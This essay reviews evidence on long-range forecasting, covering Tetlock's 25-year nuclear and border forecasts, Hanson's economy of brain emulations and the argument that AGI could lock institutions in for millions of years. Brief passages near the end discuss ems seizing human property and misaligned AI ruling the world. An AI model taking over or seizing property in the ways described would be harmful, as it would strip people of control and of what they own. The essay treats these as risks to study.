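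*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) reports a more recent test, with 2,393 predictions per model about which technological capabilities would advance between 2005 and 2023. One model used only four measures of how each capability's frontier had moved in the past. Another added twenty indicators about the products on the market, and in most years it was worse at ranking the capabilities that went on to advance above those that did not. It was also overconfident, since advances it rated highly probable happened less often than it predicted. Unlike Albright's study and Kott and Perconti's, this one found no systematic difference in predictability between the types of capability it tested. Its 19 years of tests are too few to score forecasts over a span as long as Kahn and Wiener's.

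## Political forecasts made for 25 years ahead and scored in 2022

The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked his forecasters for numerical probabilities, which Kahn and Wiener had not given for their hundred innovations. Most of his questions looked five years ahead or less, but in 1988 and 1997 he asked small groups which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which borders would change. Tetlock, Christopher Karvetski, Ville Satopää and Kevin Chen scored the answers in 2022. They describe all earlier evidence of skill at forecasting world politics that far ahead as anecdotal, so their study is important even though it had fewer than 50 forecasters.

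### Experts and dart-throwing monkeys

The 25-year questions were a sideline to the research for Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), in which 284 specialists made about 29,000 predictions, according to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014). Collins's *Expert Political judgment* describes the basic method, in which forecasters divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75 per cent, between 1.75 and 3.25 per cent, or above 3.25 per cent.

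The experts in the book beat random guessing, though not by much. They had trouble beating specialists from other fields and simple extrapolation, and they were overconfident. When they were 90 per cent sure of something, it happened only about 70 per cent of the time. The book nevertheless became famous for the mistaken claim that they did no better than chance. The Journal of Accountancy wrote that their forecasts were no more accurate than the dart-throwing of monkeys. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock recalls that the British politician Michael Gove cited the book during the Brexit debate as a reason to doubt experts.

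The economist Bryan Caplan argued in Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock* (2005) that experts' narrow win over guessing understates their skill, because Tetlock left out questions that they would have found too easy. In a later Econlib post (2007), Caplan added that the answer options made random guessing look better than it should, because someone who knew about economies had already worked out which growth rates were worth listing. In the one major comparison with laymen in Tetlock's book, psychology students at Berkeley did far worse than the experts, and worse than chance.

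Caplan's correction is fair, but it gives little reason for confidence in forecasts of a settled order, since experts have reached no consensus on that subject. The book also had no data on forecasts beyond five years, so it could not show that such forecasts were futile.

### Questions that someone might get right

Tetlock and colleagues wanted to give long-range forecasters a fair chance to show skill. Nobody can name the American president 25 years ahead, and predicting that Iceland will not build a nuclear weapon takes no expertise. They looked for a question between these extremes, about a slow-changing variable with known causes that changes in 5 to 25 per cent of cases over 25 years. They compare the task to that of an engineer who can't tell when a house will slide down a hill but can estimate how the risk grows with the slope, the soil and the storms.

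The nuclear weapons questions covered countries that had an active weapons programme, such as North Korea, had abandoned one, such as Sweden, or could plausibly develop one. Each year's list had 21 candidates, including one entry for terrorists and other non-state groups. A country counted as a nuclear power only if it officially declared itself one and had carried out a verifiable test. India and Israel had already developed weapons without declaring them, so the 1988 question was whether they would openly become nuclear powers.

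India and Pakistan declared themselves nuclear powers in 1998, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists, so there were five changes in 42 questions, or 12 per cent.

The 40 border questions covered disputes and secessionist movements that an attentive newspaper reader in 1997 could see or imagine. Nine (23 per cent) ended in a change, including the break-up of Sudan and Russia's seizures of land from Georgia and Ukraine. These outcomes were harder to judge. For example, the article counts a successful secession from Ethiopia without saying which one, and Eritrea, the obvious candidate, had already become independent in 1993.

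Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988, and four of them were specialists in nuclear weapons. Of the 34 people who made forecasts in 1997, eleven were specialists in proliferation (the spread of nuclear weapons) and nine in border conflicts, with some overlap. The others were highly educated generalists, so the study does not compare experts with the public.

### The scores

The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better, along with two mechanical forecasts for comparison.

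| Topic | Forecast | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.034 |
| | Others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.057 |
| | Base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| | No change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Borders | Specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.097 |
| | Others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.092 |
| | Base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
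| | No change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

The "no change" forecast gives every event a probability of zero. The "base rate" forecast gives every case a probability equal to the frequency later observed, such as 12 per cent for each nuclear candidate over 25 years. Nobody could have known that frequency in advance, so beating this forecast is an achievement.

This baseline is still a weaker comparison than it sounds, because it treats Sweden and North Korea alike. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that forecasters might reproduce most of what the specialists did by asking four questions: whether the state has an active weapons programme, whether it sees a threat to its existence, whether alliances or treaties could reassure it, and whether pressure or aid could persuade it to stop. They did not score a forecast built from these questions, which would have been a harder test for the specialists.

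The specialists clearly beat the others on nuclear weapons. They did slightly worse on borders, by a margin that could easily be chance. Averaging many people's forecasts improved accuracy, most of all at 25 years.

Forecasts also deteriorated faster on borders than on nuclear weapons. The Brier score for borders rose by about 0.005 for each extra year of horizon, 2.5 times the rate of about 0.002 for nuclear weapons. Because both figures are rounded to a single digit, the true ratio could be anything from under 2 to over 3.5, but a comparison with the base-rate forecast also suggests a faster decline on borders. There, the forecasters' error was about a third below that of the base-rate forecast at five and ten years, and only about an eighth below it at 25. The nuclear specialists' error at 25 years was still half that of the base-rate forecast.

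### Where the specialists' advantage lay

A forecaster can get a better Brier score by choosing more realistic probabilities or by telling likely cases from unlikely ones. To separate the two, put all forecasts with the same stated probability *f* into one group. Let *n* be the number of forecasts in a group, *x* the share of them that came true, and *N* the number of forecasts in all groups together. Then

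Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ *n*(*f* − *x*)² + (1/*N*) Σ *n* · *x*(1 − *x*)

where Σ means adding up over the groups. The first term is the calibration error. The second is called refinement, and it is zero if every group contains only events that happened or only events that did not. Lower is better for both.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten countries a 30 per cent chance of changing, and two of them change. The calibration error is (0.3 − 0.2)² = 0.01 and refinement is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, for a total of 0.17. Lowering every forecast to 20 per cent would reduce the total by only 0.01. To do much better, the forecaster has to know something about which two countries will change.

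On nuclear weapons, the specialists scored 0.002 for calibration and 0.032 for refinement, and the others scored 0.003 and 0.054. Almost all of the specialists' advantage therefore came from refinement, or telling countries apart. On borders, the two groups scored nearly the same on both measures.

The specialists overestimated proliferation less than the other forecasters did, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected them to exaggerate the danger they studied. When specialists gave a country more than a 50 per cent chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the others.

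Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, later published the average 25-year forecasts for individual countries.

| Country | Specialists | Others | Declared nuclear power by the deadline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75% | 54% | Yes |
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | Yes |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | Yes |
| Iran | 52% | 46% | No |
| Iraq | 37% | 49% | No |
| Saudi Arabia | 6% | 14% | No |
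| Japan | 5% | 10% | No |

The generalists ranked Iraq nearly level with Pakistan, whereas the specialists put Pakistan well ahead.

### Rescoring history

The specialists may have been lucky, so Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if some events had gone differently. In 2022 they informally asked colleagues which countries' nuclear status could plausibly have been different, and only Iran seemed a moderately plausible case.

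An Iranian bomb between 2008 and 2022 would have slightly increased the specialists' lead, because they had given it a higher probability than the others. If Iraq, Saudi Arabia and Libya had also acquired nuclear weapons, the lead would have shrunk from about 0.03 to 0.02 in Brier score. According to the later reply, which is more cautious, the lead would vanish quickly if an Iranian bomb set off a chain reaction "in the Arab world and beyond". In the forecasts about borders, counting Quebec, Scotland and Kurdistan as successful secessions made little difference.

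In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The proliferation specialists put it at 5 per cent within ten years and 11 per cent within 25, and the others at 13 and 18 per cent. No one used one, so the specialists scored better, averaging 0.01 against 0.06 (lower is better). If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the order would have been reversed, with the specialists scoring 0.85 and the others 0.73.

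This reversal follows arithmetically, because whoever gives a disaster the lower probability scores better if it does not happen and worse if it does. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for such questions because it penalizes people far more for dismissing a catastrophe that then occurs.

The absence of nuclear war since 1997 is also very weak evidence about which group had the better estimate. The specialists' figure of 11 per cent implied an 89 per cent chance of no nuclear war by 2022, while the other group's 18 per cent implied an 82 per cent chance. The outcome therefore shifts the odds towards the specialists' figure by a factor of only about 1.09.

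### Deterrence, transformation and the forecasts to 2097

In 1997 the forecasters also said whether they thought nuclear deterrence was fragile or robust. Those who thought it fragile forecast a higher risk of nuclear war at every horizon, and the correlation rose from 0.55 at ten years to 0.77 at a hundred. They scored worse, but only because no war had occurred, so their scores are weak evidence about whether deterrence is robust. Oddly, opinions about deterrence were unrelated to forecasts of how many countries would get nuclear weapons.

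Another question was whether world politics was going through a transformation that would make the old rules of power irrelevant, an idea that Tetlock and colleagues associate with Fukuyama's thesis. People who believed this saw a higher risk of nuclear war at every horizon than people who expected power politics to continue. Tetlock and colleagues had not expected this result. People who think the old rules are breaking down may also expect the change to be dangerous, but with 34 forecasters and so many correlations, the result could be due to chance.

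The forecasts of nuclear war by 2047 and 2097 are still open. The specialists gave 29 and 40 per cent, and the others 30 and 42 per cent, so it hardly matters which group one trusts. However, the years of peace so far change what these numbers imply. If the chance of war was 11 per cent by 2022 and 29 per cent by 2047, then the chance of war between those dates, given none before, is about 20 per cent. The same sum for the others gives about 15 per cent. The specialists were calmer about the years up to 2022, but they seem to have been more worried about the 25 years after that. (This is rough, because it treats a group's average as if one person had made all the forecasts.)

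Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, report much lower probabilities than the 1997 forecasts, but for a worse event, nuclear weapons killing at least 10 million people by 2045. The median estimate was 5 per cent among 110 specialists and 1 per cent among 41 "superforecasters", people selected for their forecasting skill. The two sets of forecasts may not conflict, because a single weapon fired at a military target would count in the 1997 forecasts but would probably kill far fewer than 10 million people.

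### How much the result can bear

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their study. They hadn't expected forecasters to show any skill at 25 years, so they asked these questions only when they had the opportunity. The study had at most 15 specialists on proliferation and nine on borders, and the specialists were largely self-identified.

The small number of events is an even bigger problem. The statistical tests for nuclear weapons treat 126 combinations of country, starting year and horizon as separate cases. Ten of these were changes, but all ten came from three events, and two of those, the Indian and Pakistani bomb tests, happened within weeks of each other. The study reports odds of less than one in a thousand that the specialists' lead was chance. The real odds must be higher, because one set of lucky guesses about South Asia and North Korea would have been counted many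 times.

The forecasters had to choose probabilities from an eleven-point scale that ran from zero to 1 in steps of 0.1. The instructions told them to round down to zero if they thought the probability was closer to zero than to 10 per cent, and 65 per cent of all their answers were zero. This rounding barely affects the Brier score. If a forecaster thought the risk was 4 per cent and had to write zero, the score changes by only 0.0016 when the event doesn't happen. But a zero could mean 4 per cent or one in a million. Nobody can use such answers to test a claim that an order will last for ever, because the claim depends on the difference between small risks and tiny ones.

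The forecasters also hurried. Most finished the nuclear questions in about an hour, or roughly a minute per forecast, since they judged 21 candidates at three horizons. More time might have improved the forecasts, but everyone was rushed, so the rush can't easily explain why expertise helped with weapons and not with borders.

One could also object that the nuclear list was full of easy cases. Tetlock and colleagues accept that they chose favourable questions in a fairly calm period, but reply that the specialists still led when only the hard cases are scored, on several definitions of "hard". One definition includes only the three countries that went nuclear. This is not a fair test, because anyone who predicted that every country would go nuclear would do well on it. The wider definition, which adds Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya, is more convincing.

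They also fitted curves to the scores and extended them to longer horizons. On these curves, soon after the 50-year mark, border forecasters would do no better than someone who answered 50 per cent to every question, while the nuclear specialists would still do comfortably better than that at 100 years. The scores cover only three horizons, which are too few to determine the shape of the curves that far ahead.

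### Why expertise helped with bombs and not with borders

Three political scientists published commentaries on the study, and Tetlock and colleagues answered them in a single reply. They credit Treisman's *What is predictable?* (2024) with the idea that expertise helps when causes are moderately regular. It doesn't help when causes are so regular that anyone can see what will happen, or so irregular that nobody can. For example, a country needs certain materials and skills to build a nuclear bomb, whereas borders change for many unrelated reasons. Treisman adds that some things, such as the effect of economic development on democracy, are easier to forecast over the long run than the short.

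To examine this idea, Tetlock and colleagues calculated how well each group separated changes from non-changes. Their measure is the chance that a randomly chosen change received a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-change, so guessing would score 0.5. Between the 5-year and 25-year forecasts, the nuclear specialists' score fell only from 0.98 to 0.97 and the generalists' from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.75, still far better than guessing. This fits Treisman's account, although he proposed it after seeing the results.

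Solingen (2024), in *Nuclear cascades or more of the same?*, offers a different explanation. According to the reply, she suspects that the generalists thought like "neorealists", who expect any threatened state that can build a bomb to do so eventually. Specialists also considered domestic politics and sanctions. The generalists did give higher probabilities than the specialists to six of the eight states that a neorealist would have wrongly suspected, such as Japan and Saudi Arabia. But neorealists should also have been confident about Pakistan and North Korea, and the generalists gave those two countries only about even odds. A simpler explanation is that the generalists knew less about each country and kept their forecasts closer together.

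Poast argues in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* that newspaper readers overestimate how easy it is to build a nuclear weapon, while border disputes require less technical knowledge. He also doubts that yes-or-no questions are the right kind, because good theories make conditional predictions. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to large-scale violence, assuming that NATO would dissolve. NATO expanded instead, and the major powers of western and central Europe stayed at peace with one another. Poast concludes that the forecast was quite accurate. That is too generous, because NATO did not dissolve and so the forecast remains untested.

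Tetlock and colleagues largely accept Poast's wider point that a government would learn more from knowing how sanctions or a threatened attack would change the risk of an Iranian bomb than from knowing the probability alone. They add that forecasts often depend on unstated conditions.

All three explanations depend on forecasters learning from earlier cases. By 1997 several countries had built nuclear weapons, others had given up trying, and borders had moved many times. The study's questions were about which countries would be next, and they were chosen to exclude kinds of change so rare that hardly any would occur in 25 years. Forecasters predicting a political order that has never existed have no earlier examples and no base rate, so the specialists' success with Pakistan and North Korea is not a test of that kind of forecast.

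## "The Age of Em": a forecast of an economy of copied minds

Without earlier cases to learn from, a forecaster can still try to work out a future order from theory. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and former programmer at Lockheed and NASA, did this in *The Age of Em* (2016). The book describes a world in which "ems", short for brain emulations, do nearly all the work. To make an em, engineers would scan a particular human brain and build a computer model that processes signals in the same way. A good enough model would behave like the original person, and an employer could talk to it and persuade it to take a job.

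Hanson assumes that ems will arrive within about a century, when other kinds of AI are still less than halfway to human ability. He also assumes that brains will still be too poorly understood to redesign, apart from a limited set of tweaks. Bayesian Investor's largely sympathetic review, *The Age of Em* (2016), found that the least certain assumptions are about how hard human-level intelligence is to understand.

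Hanson then applies standard physics, economics and social science to this one change, usually assuming competitive markets with little regulation. He calls the result a "baseline" scenario and expects the real future to be stranger.

### Why wages would fall to the cost of a computer

Suppose, using invented numbers, an em costs $1 an hour to run, including hardware, energy and cooling, and its work is worth $20 an hour. Anyone who makes another copy gains $19 an hour, so people keep making copies. Each new copy adds a little less than the one before, because earlier copies have taken the most valuable jobs and they all share the same equipment. Copying stops being worthwhile when the last copy adds about $1 an hour. Since the copies are interchangeable, no employer has to pay any of them more than that.

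In a common textbook model of production, the value added by the last worker falls with the cube root of the number of workers, if everything else stays fixed. For that value to fall from $20 to $1, the workforce would have to grow 20³ = 8,000-fold, or about 13 doublings. Human populations would need centuries to grow that much, because a new worker takes about twenty years to raise, but ems could multiply as fast as factories could build computers.

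In practice people would build more equipment too, which would keep the ems' work valuable for longer. But ems would still earn only what they cost to run. If a copy's work remained worth $20 an hour, people would compete for the hardware and energy to run more copies, and the running cost would rise towards $20, with the gain going to the owners of the hardware and energy.

Hanson estimates that almost all wages would fall to at most four times running costs, or about $4 an hour in the example, once developers had scanned about 1,000 people who could compete for jobs and found 1,000 useful tweaks. The number of people matters because copies of a single irreplaceable worker could agree to stay scarce and charge more. Governments could also keep wages up by limiting copying everywhere, but Hanson thinks this would require strong surveillance.

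### Speed, cities, clans and politics

Hanson expects the cost of running an em to be proportional to its speed. Ems might run anywhere from a million times slower than people to a million times faster, with a typical em about a thousand times faster. A signal moving at the speed of light takes a ten-thousandth of a second to travel 15 kilometres and back, which would feel like a tenth of a second to a typical em. Ems further apart would notice delays in conversation, so Hanson expects them to crowd into a few hot, dense cities, with pipes for cooling and transport filling about half the space. Most would work and relax in virtual reality. The minority with robot bodies would stand about two millimetres tall.

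Employers would copy only the best workers, so most ems would be copies of about a thousand people. All the copies of one person would form a "clan", which would manage money, accept legal liability for its members and act together in politics. At any given time most ems would be "spurs", copies made for a task of a few hours. After the task, they would end or retire to a much slower speed. Hanson thinks they would see ending as choosing to forget an afternoon, rather than as death.

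Hanson expects em society to be less democratic than ours. One vote per em would work badly among minds running at very different speeds, though votes weighted by speed might be feasible. Strong rulers would find it easier to govern, because they could think faster than their subjects and put copies of themselves in trusted posts. Fukuyama had worried that technology might undermine the case for liberal democracy by changing human nature. In Hanson's forecast, democracy weakens even though ems keep human nature almost intact, because citizens can be copied and run at different speeds.

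### A year or two that feels like millennia

In The Age of Em's *Introduction*, Hanson estimates that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years when people were foragers and every 1,000 years when they were farmers, while the industrial economy has doubled every 15 years. Growth therefore sped up by a factor of 250 with farming and about 67 with industry. Another speedup in that range would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson also estimates that today's factories could make machines equivalent to their own in one to three months. He settles on a doubling time of one month, which would make the economy about 4,000 times larger after a year.

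This pattern comes from only two past jumps, and Hanson calls it a weak clue. Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan disputed the estimate in Econlib (2016), arguing that planning rules, scarce resources and many other bottlenecks would slow growth. He said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the present yearly growth rate.

Each past era lasted for seven to ten doublings, so an economy that doubled every month would be due for another change after about a year. Hanson expects the em era to last perhaps a year or two, "after which something even stranger may follow". To an em running at a thousand times human speed, that would feel like one or two thousand years, though Hanson speaks of several millennia.

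Low wages are an equilibrium in this forecast because any rise above running costs would lead to more copying, which would bring wages back down. But Hanson does not claim that the em economy would be permanent. Elsewhere in the book, he forecasts a settled order without giving a date. He predicts that physics must eventually limit innovation and growth, and that without strong regulation by a universe-spanning government, our distant descendants will live near subsistence.

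### How confident Hanson was

In a 2016 review on Slate Star Codex, the blogger Scott Alexander quotes Hanson as expecting the analysis to usefully inform at least 30 per cent of future situations if the key assumptions hold, and at least 10 per cent whether they hold or not. These figures are modest for a book so detailed that it spends two pages on how ems will swear. They are also impossible to score, because "usefully informed" is too vague. Hanson later put the unconditional chance that the book is a useful guide at 80 per cent, but "useful guide" is also too vague to score.

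Hanson cites the accuracy scores of *The Year 2000* as evidence that forecasting can work, but he overstates how well the book did outside computing. In addition, the scored predictions were about inventions, while most of Hanson's are about how a society will live.

Another of Hanson's examples is a 1900 article by the engineer John Watkins. Alexander checked its 28 predictions and judged only eight to be even somewhat correct. Watkins expected English to drop the letters C, X and Q, presumably because they were inefficient. Alexander suspects that Hanson makes the same kind of mistake when he assumes that competition will lead ems to adopt the best institutions, including prediction markets, which Hanson has promoted for decades.

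### If the ems never come

The leading AI systems of 2026 learn from data, and nobody has emulated a human brain. Alexander noted in 2016 that researchers were still struggling to simulate a nematode worm. In 2024 scientists published a wiring map of the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many, and a wiring map alone does not show how each cell responds to signals.

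Hanson seems to have been wrong to expect brain emulation before human-level AI. AI experts had told him informally that their fields had covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to human ability in twenty years, and at that rate the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. Alexander objected that surveys of hundreds of researchers gave less than 50 years, and that Hanson apparently had not asked any neuroscientists when emulation might work. Alexander has clearly been closer to right so far.

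If trained AI reaches human level before anyone makes an em, the condition of Hanson's forecast will have failed. The usual way to score a conditional forecast is then to cancel it. Let *p* be the chance that the condition holds, *q* the chance of the outcome if it does, and *f* the forecaster's stated probability. With cancellation, the expected Brier penalty is

*p* × [*q*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *q*)*f*²]

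As with the ordinary Brier score, honesty pays: the penalty is lowest when *f* equals *q*, however small *p* is.

The forecast "if ems come first, wages will fall to running cost" should not be counted as true merely because ems do not come first. Suppose a forecaster gives ems a 10 per cent chance of coming first, and low wages a 30 per cent chance if they do. Under that rule, the forecast would be false only if ems came first and wages stayed high, which has a 7 per cent chance. The forecaster should then claim to be 93 per cent sure of the forecast, even though they think wages would probably stay high if ems came first.

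Cancellation lets people say what they like about conditions that never occur. Researchers can reduce this problem by separately scoring forecasts of whether the condition will occur. Someone who gave ems a one-in-three chance of coming first would get a Brier score of 0.11 if ems did not. Researchers can also look for earlier events that bear on the reasoning. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions whose answers would significantly change their views about AI risk. For Hanson's book, a good question would be whether the price of AI labour falls towards its running cost as suppliers compete.

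Hanson's wage argument needs only workers that are cheap to copy and suppliers that compete, so it also applies to trained AI, although the "wage" would be a fee paid to the AI's owner. His predictions about clans, romance and religion apply much less well because they depend on ems having human minds. In a 2022 Overcoming Bias post, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson discussed AGI and ems together and doubted that either would let one power take over and freeze its values. Even so, he should not get full credit if trained AI, rather than ems, produces a similar economy. Orwell was too generous to Burnham in the same way when he let Russia stand in for Germany.

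### Whether ems would stay human

Caplan's main objection is that competition would change the workers as well as their wages. If employers could copy anyone, he argues, they would choose the most "robot-like" people, who work without complaint and want little else, and would treat the copies as slaves. Most of what Hanson infers from ordinary human behaviour would then be wrong. Alexander reaches a similar conclusion by considering how employers could alter ems, for example by giving them the equivalent of permanent stimulants or taking control of the parts of their brains that produce pleasure. In the extreme case, he imagines automated firms trading only with one another, in an economy that grows for ever and benefits nobody.

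Hanson argues in the book that slavery would bring little extra profit, since free ems would already work for about what it costs to run them. He also thinks brains are too complex for ems to lose major human capacities, though they might lose some interest in sex, art or raising children. When a reader of Caplan's review suggested removing self-awareness, Hanson answered that nobody knows of a part of the brain whose removal would do this.

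His point about slavery shows that owners would gain little by withholding wages, but they might still want obedience. His point about complexity is reasonable for the start of the em era but less convincing over thousands of subjective years, when ems could test changes on copies of themselves and restore a backup if an experiment went wrong.

Hanson also replied that most of his predictions would survive even if Caplan's criticisms were right. Caplan had estimated in another Econlib (2016) post that at least 90 per cent of the details were wrong, so Hanson challenged him to check five random pages. In Bet On It's *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan checked them and lowered his estimate to 80 per cent. He accepted three passages only as "very vague, but ok". There were no ems to observe, so he judged the pages largely by his own assumption that ems would be robot-like. The 80 per cent therefore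 measures how much the two men disagree.

They also disagree about what would happen to ordinary humans, who could rarely earn wages but would own a great deal at the start. Hanson hopes that ems would treat humans as we treat pensioners, because ems would rely on the same laws to protect their own savings. Caplan replies that ems would think so fast that much more could go wrong in a calendar year. He calculates that if each generation of ems had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the risk would be around 40 per cent per calendar year.

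That figure requires about 100 generations a year. At Hanson's typical speed, with 25 subjective years to a generation, there would be 40 generations a year, and the yearly risk would be about 18 per cent. Caplan's point still holds, because the risk in each subjective year would have to be below about 1 in 19,000 for humans to have a 90 per cent chance of keeping their property through two calendar years.

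### Whether anyone would choose this

In Hanson's scenario, wages fall to subsistence without anyone deciding that they should. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen. The spread of farming is a historical example. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory, and over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer.

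Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent such a future:

- A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants.
- Independent groups could agree to restrain themselves, as the fishers of Alanya in Turkey did in the 1970s when they took turns at the best spots and enforced the rules themselves.
- Defence could become so much easier than attack that groups could ignore their competitors. Some hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life because farmers could not reach them.

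If an evolutionary future is certain when all three are missing, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

If someone puts these at 70, 60 and 70 per cent, the minimum is 29 per cent, before any reduction for the chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first. To bring it down to 5 per cent, they would need to be 95 per cent sure of one of the conditions, or about 63 per cent sure of each in turn. Assadi offers no estimate and concludes only that ruling out an evolutionary future would be a serious mistake.

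The formula depends on competition always winning unless something on the list stops it. Assadi acknowledges that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, apparently to their economic disadvantage. Such choices may be temporary luxuries, possible because people are rich and technology changes before competition can weed out bad practices. That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't establish how long such choices can last.

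However, the true probability could be well above the minimum, because a world government might collapse or fail to act, and agreements might not hold. Assadi considers machines that rivals could build together to enforce a treaty, but notes that one side might easily cheat. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write weapons-inspection software that looked correct but was designed to give false results. The winning program could wrongly identify an object with very little fissile material as a nuclear weapon.

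Assadi also warns that a world government strong enough to control competition could become a global tyranny. With no rivals, it could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and avoiding all change might help it survive.

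## The argument that AGI could keep institutions in place for millions of years

Hanson expects the em economy to last a year or two, but in *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that minds running on computers could also hold an institution in place for millions of years. They compare five views of the long-run future and defend the view that people could stabilise many features of society in many different forms, so that the outcome depends on what happens early on. The other four views are that humanity is almost certain to die out within a million years, that competition will turn all life into efficient reproducers, that moral reflection will lead everyone to the same goal, and that the future will stay unpredictable for ever.

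The argument assumes that AGI exists and claims only that people could build an institution that lasts millions of years, not that they will. Its purpose might be to keep decisions democratic, enforce a ban on some weapon, protect a religion, or do whatever a particular group of people would have wanted. The institution would have to store its goals without error, build AGI that pursues them, check later systems against the stored originals, and prevent anyone or anything from disrupting it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call the parts about storage and disruption solid. They are less sure about the AGI, because they have no argument that rules out every way its goals could change.

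### Storing a goal

A written constitution preserves its writers' words but little of their judgment. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought of a new technology. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest storing whole minds instead, such as emulations of the founders or an AGI that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with them. When a new dilemma came up, the institution would start a fresh copy of the stored mind and ask it.

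A stored mind is a very large file, and the simplest way to protect a file is to keep several copies and go with the majority wherever they differ. Suppose there are three copies, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error in a given period, and the errors are independent. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies fail together, which has a probability of

3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003

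or about 3 in a million. (This slightly overstates the danger, since the two errors would also have to match.) With five copies, the figure is about 1 in 100 million. The institution then repairs the bad copy and starts the next period with a clean set.

The same method protects calculations. Several machines do each part of the work, and the most common answer goes on to the next part. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite a result that goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann: to keep the error rate constant, a computation of *w* operations needs a number of operations proportional to *w* log *w*. The number needed per original operation thus grows slowly with the size of the computation.

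### Seven in ten million

By the compounding formula for yearly risks, an institution with even odds of lasting a million years must have a yearly chance of breakdown, *f*, that satisfies

(1 − *f*)^1,000,000 = 0.5

so *f* is about 7 in 10 million. If each period in the example above is a year, three copies are not enough, because a yearly risk of 3 in a million leaves only a 5 per cent chance of getting through a million years. Five copies raise the chance to 99 per cent. An institution that could afford AGI could certainly afford two more copies of a file, so random damage is not a serious obstacle.

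The result is very different if some errors are shared. Suppose one in a hundred of each copy's errors comes from an event that ruins all the copies at once. Such an event has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year, and adding copies cannot bring the total risk below that. The chance of surviving a million years is then about 0.005 per cent.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think independence is a fair assumption for small hardware faults but not for larger accidents, such as a meteor hitting a computer. They propose spreading copies around the world, and eventually across space, which would make losses from worn-out disks, fires and earthquakes close to independent. But distance does not help much against a flaw in software that every site runs, an attacker who exploits that flaw, or an argument that persuades every copy of the same mind. Nor does it help if the people in charge decide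 to change the goal. The three researchers' main uncertainty about whether a dominant institution could prevent worldwide destruction is cybersecurity, since centralising power may create new ways to attack everything at once.

Natural disasters can also be global. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk that they destroy humanity or permanently end civilisation at about 1 in 10,000 this century, or roughly 1 in a million a year. That is above the limit of 7 in 10 million, and on its own would leave a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that a civilisation of machines would be much hardier. It would not catch diseases, and it could run on nuclear power if an asteroid or a supervolcano filled the sky with dust. This is a good reply for the disasters they list, but it includes no estimate of the remaining risk.

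Such a risk is too small to measure by waiting. An observer would need more than four million years without a breakdown to be 95 per cent confident, from experience alone, that the yearly risk was below 7 in 10 million. Testers could run thousands of simulated copies at once and find many random faults, but every simulation would omit the dangers the testers had not imagined. Confidence that an institution will last a million years therefore has to come mostly from understanding how it could fail.

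### Making an AGI keep its goal

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that nobody has solved it, but they argue that an institution of this kind needs only an easier version. Human-level AI would be enough, and a dominant institution could ban rival systems, so its own could be slow and expensive to check. The AGI's values would not have to match the founders' exactly, because founders might prefer an AGI that mostly shared their values to generations of heirs whose values drifted further away. If alignment fails altogether, the authors expect misaligned AI to rule the world, so ordinary politics would not return.

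Even a well-aligned AGI might change later as it learns, because error correction only protects files from damage. Human values seem to be mixed up with habits and intuitions, and if an AGI's values are too, learning new facts could shift them.

Hanson's criticism is strongest here. In a 2022 review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* on Overcoming Bias, he argued that immortality does not produce stable values. Firms, cities and nations can live indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal, and software, which is also immortal, "consistently rots".

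Software usually rots because everything around it changes. An old program may be unchanged and still be useless because nobody has the machines or file formats it was written for. Hanson's example is therefore weak evidence that a mind can't be stored, and stronger evidence that it couldn't be relied on in a world it doesn't know.

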